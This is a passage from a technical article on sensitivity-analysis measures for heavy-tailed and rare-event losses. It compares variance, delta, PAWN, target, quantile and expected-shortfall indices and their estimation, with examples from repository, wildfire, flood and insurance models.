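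The deltas are about 0.33, 0.21 and 0.13, the same as for log Y. The inputs' shares of the variance of log Y are 0.55, 0.31 and 0.14. All three measures rank the inputs in the same order, which is also correct for the tail.

Extreme losses in model C typically come from all three inputs being above their medians together. A loss at the 99.9th percentile is about 4,100 times the median loss, and the inputs that produce it are typically about 99, 13 and 3 times their own medians. On a log scale, each input contributes to a large loss in proportion to the variance of its logarithm, so the variance shares of log Y describe the tail in this model better than the indices of Y itself.

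About half of the variance of Y comes from losses more than two million times the median, which occur about once in 28 million runs. If the real loss cannot reach that size, the total indices depend on outcomes that cannot happen. A simulation of a million runs will probably contain no losses that large.

Plischke (2013), in *Transformations and Invariance in Global Sensitivity Analysis*, demonstrated the problem with a smaller example, Y = e^(X_1 + 2X_2), where both inputs are standard normal. The exact first-order indices are 0.012 and 0.364, and the total indices are 0.637 and 0.988. Estimates from Y had not settled at these values after about a million model runs. Estimates from log Y converged quickly, but to the indices of log Y rather than those of Y. Borgonovo, Tarantola and colleagues (2014), in *Transformations and invariance in the sensitivity analysis of computer experiments*,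 conclude that an analyst gets the full benefit of a transformation only if the sensitivity measure is invariant to it, and that results from other measures may be misleading.

| Model and input | First-order index | Total index | Delta | Role in extreme losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: normal | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | negligible above 30 |
| A: Pareto | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.05 | causes nearly all above 30 |
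| B: ordinary losses Z | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.999 | none |
| B: switch | 0.37 | 0.999 | 0.002 | decides whether they occur |
| B: severity | 0.0006 | 0.63 | 0.001 | decides how large they are |
| C: log standard deviation 2 | 0.038 | 0.98 | 0.33 | about 55% on a log scale |
| C: log standard deviation 1.5 | 0.006 | 0.90 | 0.21 | about 31% |
| C: log standard deviation 1 | 0.001 | 0.63 | 0.13 | about 14% |

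### Breiman's lemma

Products behave differently when one factor has a power-law tail. Suppose the loss is Θ·X, where X has tail index a and Θ is an independent, non-negative factor with a lighter tail. Breiman's lemma states that for large t

P(ΘX > t) ≈ E[Θ^a] · P(X > t)

The product has the same tail index as X, and Θ changes only the constant in front. Cui and Wang (2024), in *A Breiman's theorem for conditional dependent random vector and its applications*, attribute the result for tail indices up to 1 to Leo Breiman and its extension to all tail indices to later work. The usual condition is that Θ has a finite moment of order slightly above a.

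The reason is clearest when X is Pareto with minimum 1. If Θ = θ, the loss exceeds t when X exceeds t/θ, which has probability (θ/t)^a as long as θ is below t. Values of Θ above t are too rare to matter, so averaging over Θ gives approximately E[Θ^a]·t^(−a). Hazra notes that for an exact Pareto input, it is enough for Θ to have a finite moment of order a.

For example, let X have a tail index of 1.5, and let Θ be lognormal with median 1 and log standard deviation 1. Then E[Θ^1.5] is e^1.125, or 3.08, and the chance of a loss above 1,000 is about 1 in 10,000. Fixing Θ at its mean would lower this chance by about a third. Fixing X at its mean would lower it to about three in a billion, because the loss would no longer have a power-law tail.

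But the lighter factor, the lognormal Θ, still matters. An extreme loss is about 140 times as probable when Θ is at its 95th percentile as when it is at its 5th. The Pareto factor makes extreme losses possible, but their probability also depends strongly on Θ. "The heaviest tail takes over" is therefore a weaker statement for products than for sums, where learning the lighter input barely changes the probability of a sufficiently large loss.

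Delta ranks the lognormal factor first in this example, and so does the variance of log Y, 69% of which comes from that factor. These rankings could help someone forecast the probability of a disaster, but they would not identify which factor to cap in order to prevent one.

The lemma does not apply to model C, because lognormal tails eventually fall faster than any power. If two Pareto factors have the same tail index, neither dominates. The product's tail is then heavier than either factor's by a ratio that grows like ln t, and a large loss may come from one extreme factor or from two moderately large ones.

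Correlation between the factors can change the constant. Cui and Wang consider cases where large values of X become s(θ) times as likely when Θ = θ, which makes the constant E[s(Θ)·Θ^a]. Under the Frank distribution, a common model of correlation, s never exceeds k/(1 − e^(−k)), where k measures the strength of the dependence. At k = 5, correlation can therefore raise the probability of extreme losses at most about fivefold, and it does not change the tail index. Stronger forms of dependence, in which s has no upper limit, could have a larger effect.

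### A few runs can decide the ranking

Models of nuclear waste repositories have some features of both B and C. Becker (2014), in *Improvement of the Reliability and Robustness of Variance-Based Sensitivity Analysis*, ran a model of a German repository for high-level waste 3,000 times, with 31 uncertain inputs. Salt usually seals the waste completely, so only 491 runs produced any radiation dose. The 25 runs with the highest peak doses, 0.83% of all runs, accounted for half of the variance.

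The volume of brine trapped in the salt was the most important input, but between about 400,000 and 600,000 years after closure its first-order index fell below 0.04, barely above those of the irrelevant inputs. When Becker compressed the doses with three functions, one logarithmic and two based on small powers, the brine volume's index stayed between 0.32 and 0.44 over the same period.

Compression made the result more stable, but the indices then measured influence on the compressed dose instead of the original dose. In a model of a repository for less-radioactive waste, the rate at which the salt closes in on the sealed waste area ranked first for the original doses, with an index of up to 0.2. The seal's initial permeability ranked first for the compressed doses, at 0.30 to 0.38. Permeability largely determines when the seal fails, which typically changes the dose by a factor of 100 to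 1,000.

Becker rejects a plain logarithm because it gives a thousandfold change the same weight at a harmless dose as at a dangerous one. For safety, a doubling near the legal limit may matter more than a thousandfold change at a harmless dose. The same objection applies to delta. Becker's functions partly avoid this problem by treating doses below a chosen threshold differently from those above it.

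### The fire-spread study

Chen and Li (2024), in *Comparison of global sensitivity analysis methods for a fire spread model*, found that the methods clearly disagreed when applied to a model of fire speed in Australian eucalypt forest. The model's inputs are wind speed, humidity, air temperature and the age of the fuel on the forest floor. At wind speeds up to 5 km/h, the fire's speed depends only on humidity and temperature. Above 5 km/h, an extra term that grows with wind speed and fuel age makes the fire faster.

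Chen and Li gave all four inputs normal distributions, cut off at realistic limits, and varied the mean wind speed from 2 to 8 km/h. All the measures ranked the inputs in the same order when the wind speed was almost always on one side of the threshold, but the rankings differed when it could fall on either side. The table shows the results for a mean wind speed of 4.7 km/h and a standard deviation of 0.5 km/h, where the wind speed exceeds the threshold in 27% of cases.

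| Input | Total index | Mutual information | Delta | PAWN index (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | 0.920 | 0.611 | 0.354 | 0.502 |
| Humidity | 0.099 | 0.801 | 0.193 | 0.605 |
| Fuel age | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.100 | 0.077 |
| Temperature | 0.009 | 0.028 | 0.109 | 0.207 |

Wind has by far the largest total index. It also has the largest delta, but less than twice that of the next input, while humidity ranks first by mutual information and PAWN.

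Chen and Li explain the result by fixing one input at a time. When all inputs vary, the variance is 246. Fixing the wind at its mean lowers the variance to 20, because the fire never enters the faster regime and the long right tail disappears. Even with the wind fixed at 5.7 km/h, well inside the faster regime, the variance is only 145. Fixing the humidity leaves the tail in place, and at a low humidity of 16% the variance rises to 306. But humidity determines most of the variation among slow fires, which are the majority, so it scores high on measures that weight outcomes by their probability.

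The published deltas and PAWN indices cannot all be right. With enough runs, the mean PAWN index cannot exceed delta, yet for humidity the published index is 0.605 and delta is 0.193. A rough recalculation from the model's equations gives a delta of about 0.47 for humidity and 0.35 for wind, with mean Kolmogorov–Smirnov measures of about 0.4 and 0.34. With these values, delta also ranks humidity first, and the disagreement with variance is greater than in the published table.

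The low delta probably comes from the kernel method that Chen and Li used to smooth the densities. The amount of smoothing usually depends on the spread of the whole output, and the fast fires increase that spread. Too much smoothing blurs the narrow peak of slow fires, where humidity has most of its effect. Plischke reported that kernel estimates of delta also failed on the original scale of the lognormal example.

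As the mean wind speed rises and the tail grows, wind overtakes humidity at a different point under each measure. Under the total index, this happens at a mean of 4.2 km/h, when only about 5% of fires are in the faster regime. Under mutual information it happens at 4.8 km/h, when the share is 34%, and under PAWN at 4.9 km/h, when it is 42%. The published figure for delta is 4.6 km/h, or 21%, but this is probably too low because the scores for humidity are underestimated.

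Chen and Li call the variance ranking "radical" and suggest that it may be a poor basis for decisions here. They recommend choosing a measure according to its purpose. But the variance ranking is better for planning evacuations. When the wind is at or below 5 km/h, fire spreads at no more than 76 metres per hour, even at the lowest humidity and highest temperature the study allows. Every faster fire, about 13% of the total at a mean wind speed of 4.7 km/h, requires wind above 5 km/h.

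The example is a mild case. Its inputs are all bounded, so its output is also bounded and not strictly heavy-tailed, although Chen and Li use the term. The faster regime also occurs more often than the switch in model B.

### When each measure misses the source of large losses

A simple model gives the approximate conditions. Suppose ordinary losses have standard deviation σ, and a rare event with probability p adds a loss of M. When p is small, the event's share of the variance is about

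pM² / (σ² + pM²)

The share is above one half when M is larger than σ/√p. For an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000, that is a loss of more than about 32 standard deviations. Delta is at most 2p for any M.

| Probability of the event | Size in standard deviations | Share of variance | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.91 | 0.002 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.00002 |
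| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.00002 |

Variance therefore misses a tail driver when the losses it causes are too small or too rare to outweigh ordinary variation. In model A, for example, the Pareto input produces nearly every loss above 30 but has a small variance. The first-order index can also be close to zero for an input that acts through a rare switch, so the analyst has to calculate the total index. Neither index exists if the variance is infinite. A simulation may also contain no catastrophes. In model B, there is a 37% chance that the switch never turns on in 1,000 runs, and the estimated indices would then attribute all of the variance to Z.

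When losses are rare but large enough for pM² to exceed σ², as in model B, the total index identifies a driver that delta misses. The variance must also be finite, and the simulation must include enough of the rare losses to estimate it. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss, 2021) describes both variance-based and moment-independent indices as focusing mostly on the central part of the output. This is a fair description of delta, but variance can depend mostly on the tail. In model B, more than 99.9% of the variance comes from 0.1% of the outcomes.

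Delta can identify an input that drives the tail if that input also affects ordinary losses. The most uncertain factor in model C has the highest delta because it matters at every scale. In model A, if the normal input's standard deviation were 0.1 instead of 5, the Pareto input would rank first by both delta and variance. It would still rank first by delta if its tail index were 1.5, which would make its variance infinite and variance-based indices unavailable.

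Variance and whole-distribution rankings both fail for an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 and a loss of 100 standard deviations. The event contributes only 9% of the variance and has a delta of 0.00002, although ordinary variation would essentially never produce a loss that large. To identify the cause of such a loss, the analyst needs a measure based only on the losses above a threshold, or on the probability of exceeding it.

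## Measures aimed at the tail

Target sensitivity analysis measures how inputs affect whether the loss exceeds a threshold t, while conditional sensitivity analysis measures how they affect the size of the loss once it has exceeded t. Il Idrissi and colleagues credit this distinction to Raguet and Marrel. In their example of a river and a dyke, target analysis measures what influences whether a flood occurs, rather than what influences the water level, as an ordinary analysis would.

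### Passing the threshold, and the size of the loss beyond it

Derennes and colleagues build a target measure by applying delta to an output that records only whether the loss exceeds t. That output has two possible values, so the total variation distance is just the change in the probability of exceeding t:

η_i = E[ |P(Y > t | X_i) − P(Y > t)| ]

This cannot be larger than 2P(Y > t), so it is tiny for any rare event, just as delta was for the switch in model B. Bayes' theorem offers a way out. Let f(x) be the density of the input and f(x | Y > t) its density among the runs that exceed t. Then

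P(Y > t | X_i = x) = P(Y > t) · f(x | Y > t) / f(x)

Substituting this into the definition of η_i and averaging over x gives

η_i = P(Y > t) × (integral of |f(x | Y > t) − f(x)| dx)

The integral is twice a total variation distance. Dividing η_i by its ceiling of 2P(Y > t) therefore leaves the target index:

η̄_i = d_TV(X_i, X_i | Y > t)

An analyst can read this index from the inputs alone, by comparing a histogram of the input in the runs where the loss exceeded t with the input's original distribution. If the two look the same, the input by itself has no effect on whether the loss exceeds t.

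The conditional index is delta computed only from the runs above t:

δ_i^t = E[ d_TV(Y | Y > t, Y | Y > t and X_i) ]

The average here runs over the values the input takes among exceedances.

Derennes and colleagues use a toy model to show how much the two indices can differ. The output is X_1, plus the absolute value of X_2 whenever X_1 is above 3. X_1 and X_2 are normal with mean zero and variances of 1 and 5. At a threshold of 3, X_1 alone determines whether the output exceeds the threshold, so the target indices are 0.9987 for X_1 and 0 for X_2. Beyond the threshold, X_2 has more influence, with conditional indices of 0.08 for X_1 and 0.77 for X_2.

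### Models A and B again

The table shows both indices for model A (a normal input plus a Pareto input) with a threshold of 30, and for model B (ordinary losses plus a lognormal severity that a rare switch turns on) with a threshold of 100.

| Model and input | Delta | Target index | Conditional index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: normal | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| A: Pareto | 0.05 | 0.997 | 0.55 |
| B: ordinary losses Z | 0.999 | 0.0001 | below 0.001 |
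| B: switch | 0.002 | 0.999 | 0 |
| B: severity | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.997 |

In model A, both tail indices reverse delta's ranking of the inputs. Model B needs both indices, because an analyst would drop the severity if they computed only the target index, and the switch if they computed only the conditional index. Severity hardly affects whether the loss passes 100, because 99% of severities are above 100, but it almost completely determines the size of losses above 100. The switch is on in every run with a loss above 100, so it doesn't vary there and its conditional index is zero.

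An earlier version of the paper, *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent sensitivity measures for reliability analysis* (Derennes, Morio and Simatos, 2018), includes a smoother example. The output is X_1 + X_2², where both inputs are standard normal. Failure means an output above 15, which has a probability of about 1 in 8,000.

| Input | Delta | Target index | Conditional index |
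|---|---|---|---|
| X_1 | 0.493 | 0.209 | 0.001 |
| X_2 | 0.305 | 0.997 | 0.414 |

Delta ranks X_1 first, while both tail indices rank X_2 first. The conditional index of X_1 is almost zero because the upper tail of X_2² is close to exponential, and an exponential tail has the same shape wherever it starts. Learning X_1 therefore changes how large X_2² must be for the output to reach 15, but barely changes how far the output then exceeds 15.

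A test case in the same preprint is a mass held by two springs and hit by a sudden load. This system fails about 9 times in 100,000. The length of the springs at rest is the most influential of the six inputs as measured by delta, but that length has almost no influence on the output once the system has failed.

### Which threshold, and how many runs beyond it

One objection to target indices is that they depend on the threshold t. In model A, lowering the threshold from 30 to 10 raises the normal input's target index from 0.18 to 0.81 and lowers the Pareto input's from 0.997 to 0.17. In model B, the severity's target index rises from 0.011 at a threshold of 100 to 0.5 at 1,000 and 0.95 at 5,000.

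I don't think this is a defect when the threshold is set by something outside the analysis, such as the height of a dyke or an insurer's capital. The inputs that cause moderate losses in model A do differ from those that cause extreme ones. But if nobody can say how large a loss must be to count as catastrophic, any single threshold is arbitrary, and the analyst should compute the indices over a range of thresholds and report where the order of the inputs changes.

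Raising the threshold also leaves fewer runs to estimate from. Of 10,000 runs of model B, about ten exceed 100. If an analyst estimates a target index from ten exceedances, using a histogram with five equally likely bins, an inert input will score about 0.24 on average, far above the severity's true index of 0.011. With 1,000 exceedances, the inert input's average score falls to about 0.025.

Rare-event sampling steers model runs towards the tail and can supply more exceedances, but these exceedances are not as good as independent draws. In the X_1 + X_2² example, Derennes and colleagues used 5,000 such points to estimate the conditional index of X_1. Their estimates averaged 0.072, while the true value is 0.001. They attribute the error to dependence between the points. Taking ten times as many steps to separate the points lowered the estimate to 0.021.

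Variance-based indices also have a target version, which replaces the loss with an indicator that is 1 above t and 0 otherwise. Its weakness in the tail is that interactions between inputs can account for much of the variance. For a sum of three independent standard normal inputs, Il Idrissi and colleagues show that the share of variance due to the three-way interaction grows as the threshold becomes more extreme, because several inputs must be large at once for the sum to pass a high threshold. In model A at a threshold of 30, the normal input has a first-order target index below 0.001 but a total target index of about 0.25.

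Il Idrissi and colleagues propose dividing up these interactions with target Shapley effects, which are never negative and add up to 1 even when the inputs are correlated. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) estimates these effects, with error bounds, for large numbers of correlated inputs from a single sample of failure points.

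### PAWN on part of the output range

An analyst can restrict PAWN to the tail by looking for the largest gap between the cumulative distributions only at losses of t or more:

KS_t(x) = max over y ≥ t of |F(y|x) − F(y)|

This gap is at least as large as the change in the probability of exceeding t, because the comparison includes y = t. The mean version of restricted PAWN is therefore at least η_i. It has the same upper bound, 2P(Y > t), so its scores shrink as the event becomes rarer.

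In model B, restricting PAWN to losses above 100 corrects the ranking of the inputs. The score of the ordinary losses Z falls from about 0.75 to below 0.000001, while the switch scores 0.002 and the severity 0.00075. Dividing by the ceiling raises the last two scores to 1.0 and 0.38, which makes them easier to read but does not reduce sampling noise.

Discarding every run at or below t and calculating PAWN from the rest gives a different, conditional measure. Under this measure, the severity scores about 0.75, the maximum for the mean version, and the switch scores zero. "PAWN for extreme outputs" could describe either calculation, so a reader needs to know which one the analyst used.

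### Quantile-based measures

Instead of fixing a threshold and watching the probability of exceeding it, an analyst can fix a probability and watch the threshold. Let q(α) be the α-quantile of the loss and q(α | X_i) its α-quantile once the input is known. Kucherenko and Song define

q̄_i(α) = E[ |q(α) − q(α | X_i)| ]

and a second version that squares the difference. They divide each score by the sum over all inputs to get shares. The squared version resembles Chun, Han and Tak's measure from 2000, which averages over all quantiles where Kucherenko and Song pick one. For a sum of independent normal inputs, the squared shares at the median equal the first-order indices.

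The level α has to be high enough to reach the event of interest. In model B, the severity scores almost zero at α = 0.99. The switch is off in 99.9% of runs, so the 0.99 quantile is an ordinary loss of about 2.3 whatever the severity. The score is also in units of loss, which is a problem when an input with an infinite mean is added to the others, because learning that input moves the quantile by an amount whose average is infinite.

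Fort, Klein and Rachdi (2013), in *New sensitivity analysis subordinated to a contrast*, start from the feature of the output that the analyst wants to estimate. They choose a contrast, which is a penalty ψ(Y; θ) whose average is smallest when θ equals that feature. The index is the share of the smallest average penalty that the analyst expects to remove by learning the input:

S_i = ( min E[ψ(Y; θ)] − E[ min E[ψ(Y; θ) | X_i] ] ) / min E[ψ(Y; θ)]

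Each minimum is over θ. As with the scoring rules discussed earlier, the squared error (Y − θ)² gives the ordinary first-order index. With the squared error of the indicator of Y > t, the feature is the probability of exceeding t and S_i is the first-order target index. For the α-quantile, the contrast is

ψ(Y; θ) = (Y − θ)(α − 1{Y ≤ θ})

where 1{Y ≤ θ} equals 1 if Y is at most θ and 0 otherwise.

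Their test case is a loss Y = X_1 + X_2, where X_1 is exponential with mean 1 and X_2 is the negative of an independent exponential variable with mean 1. X_1 can only add to the loss, and X_2 can only reduce it. Their formulas give the following values.

| Level α | Quantile index of X_1 | Quantile index of X_2 | First-order index of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
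| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.5 |

A very large loss requires a large X_1, but X_2 only has to be near zero, which it often is. Variance and delta don't distinguish between the two inputs because neither measure depends on whether an input increases or reduces the loss. Kucherenko and Song tested a version with four exponential inputs, two added and two subtracted, where every input has a first-order index of 0.25 and a delta of 0.197. Their quantile measures separated the inputs that increase the loss from those that reduce it at both high and low α.

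### Expected shortfall and expected excess loss

Like delta, the target and conditional indices ignore the size of a loss, apart from its position relative to t. Expected shortfall, a standard risk measure in finance, does register size. At level α it is the average of the worst 1 − α of losses, so if t is the α-quantile of a continuous loss,

ES_α(Y) = E[Y; Y above t] / (1 − α)

It is the expected catastrophic loss divided by the probability of a catastrophe.

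The quantile index that Fort and colleagues define turns out to measure expected shortfall. At its minimum, θ equals the quantile q, and the average penalty is

E[Y − q; Y above q] − (1 − α)(E[Y] − q) = (1 − α)(ES_α(Y) − E[Y])

Using this in the formula for the index gives

S_i = ( ES_α(Y) − E[ES_α(Y | X_i)] ) / ( ES_α(Y) − E[Y] )

The index therefore measures how much learning the input lowers expected shortfall on average. In model B, the severity's index is about 0.41 at α = 0.9995 and 0.74 at α = 0.9999, but close to zero at α = 0.999. At that level, the worst 0.1% of losses includes practically every run with the switch on. Learning the severity then replaces the average severity with its actual value, and the two are equal on average, so expected shortfall barely changes on average. The switch's index is about 0.98 or more at all three levels.

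Tsanakas and Millossovich (2016), in *Sensitivity analysis using risk measures*, ask instead what happens to expected shortfall if an input becomes slightly larger in proportion. For a smooth model g, the answer is

E[ X_i · ∂g/∂x_i | Y > t ]

where t is again the α-quantile. Dividing by the expected shortfall gives an elasticity: a score of 0.6 means that scaling the input up by 1% raises expected shortfall by about 0.6%. When the loss is a sum of its inputs, the formula reduces to E[X_i | Y > t], the average contribution of the input to a catastrophe. In model A, losses above 30 average about 48.4, of which the Pareto input supplies 46.1 and the normal input 2.3.

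The example is an insurer with two lines of business. Claims average 153 in the first line, with a standard deviation of 44, and 200 in the second, with a standard deviation of 10. An inflation factor with mean 1.05 multiplies both. Unless it defaults, a reinsurer pays the part of the total above 380, up to a limit of 30. The table gives the elasticity of the expected shortfall at the 95% level to each input, split into a part due to the input's mean and a part due to its deviations from the mean.

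| Input | Part due to mean | Part due to deviation | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims, first line | 0.340 | 0.227 | 0.567 |
| Claims, second line | 0.446 | 0.008 | 0.454 |
| Inflation | 1.018 | 0.001 | 1.019 |
| Reinsurer's default | 0.004 | 0.039 | 0.043 |

Inflation has the largest elasticity only because it multiplies all the claims, and its uncertainty contributes almost nothing. The deviation column is a better guide to which uncertainty drives the tail. It ranks the first line of business highest, followed by the default.

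Tsanakas and Millossovich advise against ranking inputs by their effect on a single quantile. They suggest plotting the sensitivity against the quantile instead. Under the reinsurance contract, for example, extra claims do not change the insurer's loss while the reinsurer is paying, so the sensitivity to claims dips over that range of quantiles and rises again once the contract is exhausted. Expected shortfall averages over the quantiles above α, which smooths out these dips but can also hide what happens below α.

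The target index can also be made to register size with a small change. Replace the indicator of Y > t by the excess loss, which is Y − t above the threshold and zero below it. If m is the expected excess loss and m(x) its value given X_i = x, the size-weighted index is

E[ |m(X_i) − m| ] / (2m)

By the same steps as before, this equals the total variation distance between the input's original distribution and its distribution after weighting each run by its excess loss. In model B at a threshold of 100, the switch scores 0.999 and the severity 0.41. The severity's ordinary target index was 0.011, so this single measure detects both inputs that matter, but it no longer separates frequency from size.

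All the measures in this group require a finite mean. If the tail index of the loss is 1 or less, expected shortfall and expected excess loss are both infinite. The target and conditional indices are still defined because they use only probabilities. An analyst who needs a measure that reflects the size of losses has to cap the loss and check how much the results depend on the cap.

The cap may affect a ranking less than it affects the mean. Suppose a rare switch turns on a Pareto-distributed severity with a tail index of 0.5 and a minimum of 1, and the threshold is zero. Raising the cap from 10,000 to a million raises the mean severity tenfold, as in the earlier example, but raises the severity's size-weighted index only from 0.86 to 0.96.

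### Reverse stress tests

A reverse stress test starts from a bad result and asks how the inputs would have to shift to produce it. Makam, Millossovich and Tsanakas (2021), in *Sensitivity analysis with χ2-divergences*, do this without running the model again. They give each existing run a weight, so that the weighted average of the loss rises to a chosen level, and among all the possible sets of weights they choose the one with the smallest variance. (The variance of the weights is the χ²-divergence between the original and the stressed distributions.) For a moderate stress, the solution is a straight line:

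weight of run k = 1 + (increase in the mean / variance of Y) × (y_k − mean of Y)

For a larger stress, this formula would give some runs negative weights, and the method sets those weights to zero.

Makam and colleagues apply the method to 100,000 runs of a similar insurance model and raise the mean loss by 10%. Mean claims rise by 17.4% in the first line of business and 4.0% in the second, and inflation rises by 1.6%. The share of reinsurance recoveries lost by the insurer more than doubles, but its original mean is only 0.1. To compare inputs on one scale, they divide each shift by the largest shift that any reweighting with the same divergence could achieve. The scores are 0.79 for the first line, 0.57 for lost recoveries, 0.43 for the second line and 0.37 for inflation.

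Inflation ranks last here, although it had the largest elasticity in the earlier example. Elasticity is measured by scaling every input by the same percentage, which gives a high rank to an input that multiplies everything, while a reverse stress test moves each input only as far as its own uncertainty makes plausible.

As long as the weights follow the straight line, the shift in an input's mean is proportional to the input's covariance with the loss, and the score after the division is exactly their correlation. Stressing the mean loss is therefore closer to a variance-based analysis than to a tail analysis. The analyst can aim at the tail by stressing the expected excess loss above a threshold, which the method also allows.

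In model B, doubling the expected excess loss above 100 this way raises the probability that the switch is on from 0.001 to 0.00134 and the average excess in a catastrophe by 49%. The least drastic way to double the expected excess is therefore to make catastrophes both somewhat more frequent and somewhat larger. Because severity has no effect while the switch is off, its mean across all runs rises by less than 0.1%, and an analyst who looked only at that mean would miss the change in severity.

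Other reverse stress tests measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and their solution has weights proportional to e^(βY) for some β. For a heavy-tailed loss, the average of e^(βY) is infinite for every positive β, so the solution does not exist in theory and is unstable in simulations. In tests with 1,000 runs, the standard error of inflation's score was 0.088 with this divergence and 0.029 with the χ² version.

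The χ² version works poorly when the losses have infinite variance, because its formula for the weights divides by the variance. As runs accumulate, smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights are enough to raise the mean by the same amount. Most of the increase comes from a few enormous losses, so the test shows little about the inputs beyond their values in those runs.

### When one ranking hides several

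The difference between the switch and the severity in model B is an instance of a general problem: the inputs that matter can change from one part of the output range to another. Kozlova, Helo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Global Importance*, propose a heterogeneity index, H, that measures how much they change. The analyst divides the runs into regions, for example by the size of the output, and computes variance-based indices for each region. Each input gets its first-order index plus half of its interaction with every other input. The analyst then rescales the indices in each region to add up to 1, giving a profile, and compares every pair of regions:

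H = average over pairs (r, s) of ½ × (sum over inputs of |S_i,r − S_i,s|)

H is 0 if the inputs have the same relative importance in every region, and 1 if no two regions share an influential input. If one of two inputs has 80% of the importance in one region and 20% in the other, H is 0.6.

Kozlova and colleagues test the index on a version of the river and dyke model. With 100,000 runs and five regions of equal probability, H is 0.19 for the water depth and 0.23 for the water level relative to the top of the dyke. But floods make up about 0.03% of runs, so even the top fifth consists almost entirely of runs without a flood. When they use three million runs and compare floods with all other runs, H rises to 0.64 and 0.68.

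The profiles show that dyke height is the main overall source of variation in the water level relative to the top of the dyke. Once a flood has begun, dyke height matters much less, and a coefficient describing how easily water flows over the river bed contributes most. The overall ranking therefore gives an analyst little information about what makes floods severe, though it gives a good deal about what prevents them.

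The analyst had to define the flood region in advance, because H does not find the rare regime by itself. H also depends on the number of regions, and Kozlova and colleagues suggest starting with five and trying several other numbers if the model may contain sudden switches. H measures the strength of an effect but not its direction. In a model of the carbon footprint of wooden pallets, H across the two disposal methods is only 0.03, even though reusing a pallet more often lowers emissions if it ends up in landfill and raises them if it is burned. Reuse raises emissions in the second case because the accounting credits burned wood with replacing fossil fuel.

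The flood results also show that indices from a rare region can be unreliable. An earlier analysis with 100,000 runs contained 23 floods, and its indices within the flood region added up to more than 8, when they should add up to about 1. Even with 900 to 1,000 floods, the sum for water depth ranged from 0.31 to 0.97 over ten repetitions. H was steadier, between 0.61 and 0.74, because it uses only relative importance. For a loss with a tail index of 2 or less, more runs would not help, because the variance within the top region is infinite however high the region starts.

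## Estimating the measures when outputs span orders of magnitude

Models A, B and C are simple enough for an analyst to calculate their deltas exactly. For a real model, the analyst has to estimate the measures from a limited number of runs. This is harder when some losses are thousands or millions of times larger than others, because a few runs can dominate the calculation.

### The double loop

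The original method for estimating delta uses two loops. The outer loop draws a value for the input, and the inner loop runs the model many times with the input fixed at that value. Plischke and Borgonovo give the total number of runs as k × n_ext × n_int, where k is the number of inputs, n_ext is the number of outer values for each input, and n_int is the number of inner runs for each value. With 12 inputs, 100 outer values and 1,000 inner runs, the analysis needs 1.2 million runs, which would take more than two years at one minute per run.

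Variance-based indices could be estimated with less computation using pick-freeze, which keeps one input's values and redraws all the others. For k inputs and samples of size n, it needs (k + 2)n runs to estimate every first-order and total index, or 14,000 runs for 12 inputs and n = 1,000. For delta, *A new computational method of a moment-independent uncertainty importance measure* (2008) offered a simpler calculation, and Castaings, Borgonovo and Morris (2012) compared sampling plans that needed fewer runs. They warned that errors in density-based estimates can lead to misleading conclusions. Derennes and colleagues mention another fast method, but later simulations suggested that it might not converge to delta.

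### Sorting one sample into bins

Given-data estimation removes the inner loop. The analyst runs the model n times with every input varying, then does the following for each input:

1. Sort the runs by the value of the input.
2. Cut the sorted list into M bins of about n/M runs each.
3. Compare the outputs in each bin with all n outputs, using whichever distance defines the measure.
4. Average the M distances.

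The runs in a bin have similar values of the input, so the analyst uses them in place of the inner loop's runs at a single value. The 2018 version of PAWN follows this procedure with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. To estimate the first-order index, the analyst divides the variance of the bin means by the variance of all the outputs, a method Karl Pearson published in 1905.

*Bayesian estimation of probabilistic sensitivity measures* (2019) points out that the number of model runs required equals the sample size, however many inputs the model has. The method also works on old simulations that are impractical to repeat.

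### How many bins?

As with PAWN's intervals, wide bins miss part of an input's effect, while narrow bins add noise, which raises estimates of distances such as delta.

Plischke and Borgonovo set the number of bins, M, to the smaller of n/64 and 32, where n is the number of runs. This divides 512 runs into eight bins of 64, and 65,536 runs into 32 bins of 2,048. They report that the choice of M matters mainly below about 2,000 runs. However, the proof that such estimates converge to the true value requires both the number of bins and the number of runs in each to keep growing. If the number of bins stops at 32, extra runs make the estimate more precise but don't remove the error caused by the width of the bins.

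Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025) show in *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* that this error can be large. One of their test models includes the square of a normal input. With 50 equally likely bins, the estimate of that input's first-order index was still clearly too low after 100,000 runs, because the outermost bins are wide and the square changes fastest there. Equal-width bins gave a more accurate estimate because the poorly estimated outer bins contained few runs and so had little weight.

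The problem is worse for a heavy-tailed input. In model A, the Pareto input has a tail index of 2.5 and a first-order index of 0.08. With 32 equally likely bins, the top bin covers every value above 4 and contains half of the input's variance, so the estimate converges to about 0.04. Even 1,000 bins would leave a quarter of the variance inside the top bin, and reducing that to a tenth would take 100,000.

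Bins of equal width work poorly when outputs span orders of magnitude. In a sample of 10,000 draws from a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and tail index 1.5, the largest draw is typically around 460. If the analyst divides the range from 1 to 460 into 50 equal bins, about 97% of the draws fall into the first one. Portone and colleagues suggest plotting the output against each input to see where the bins need to be narrow.

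### Why kernel estimates fail

To calculate delta from its definition, the analyst needs a density for each bin and one for the whole sample. The usual method, kernel density estimation, places a small hump over every output and adds the humps together:

f(y) ≈ (1/(nh)) × (sum over runs of K((y − y_j)/h))

K is the shape of the hump, often a normal curve, and h is its width, called the bandwidth. Increasing h makes the estimated density less jagged but blurs its detail.

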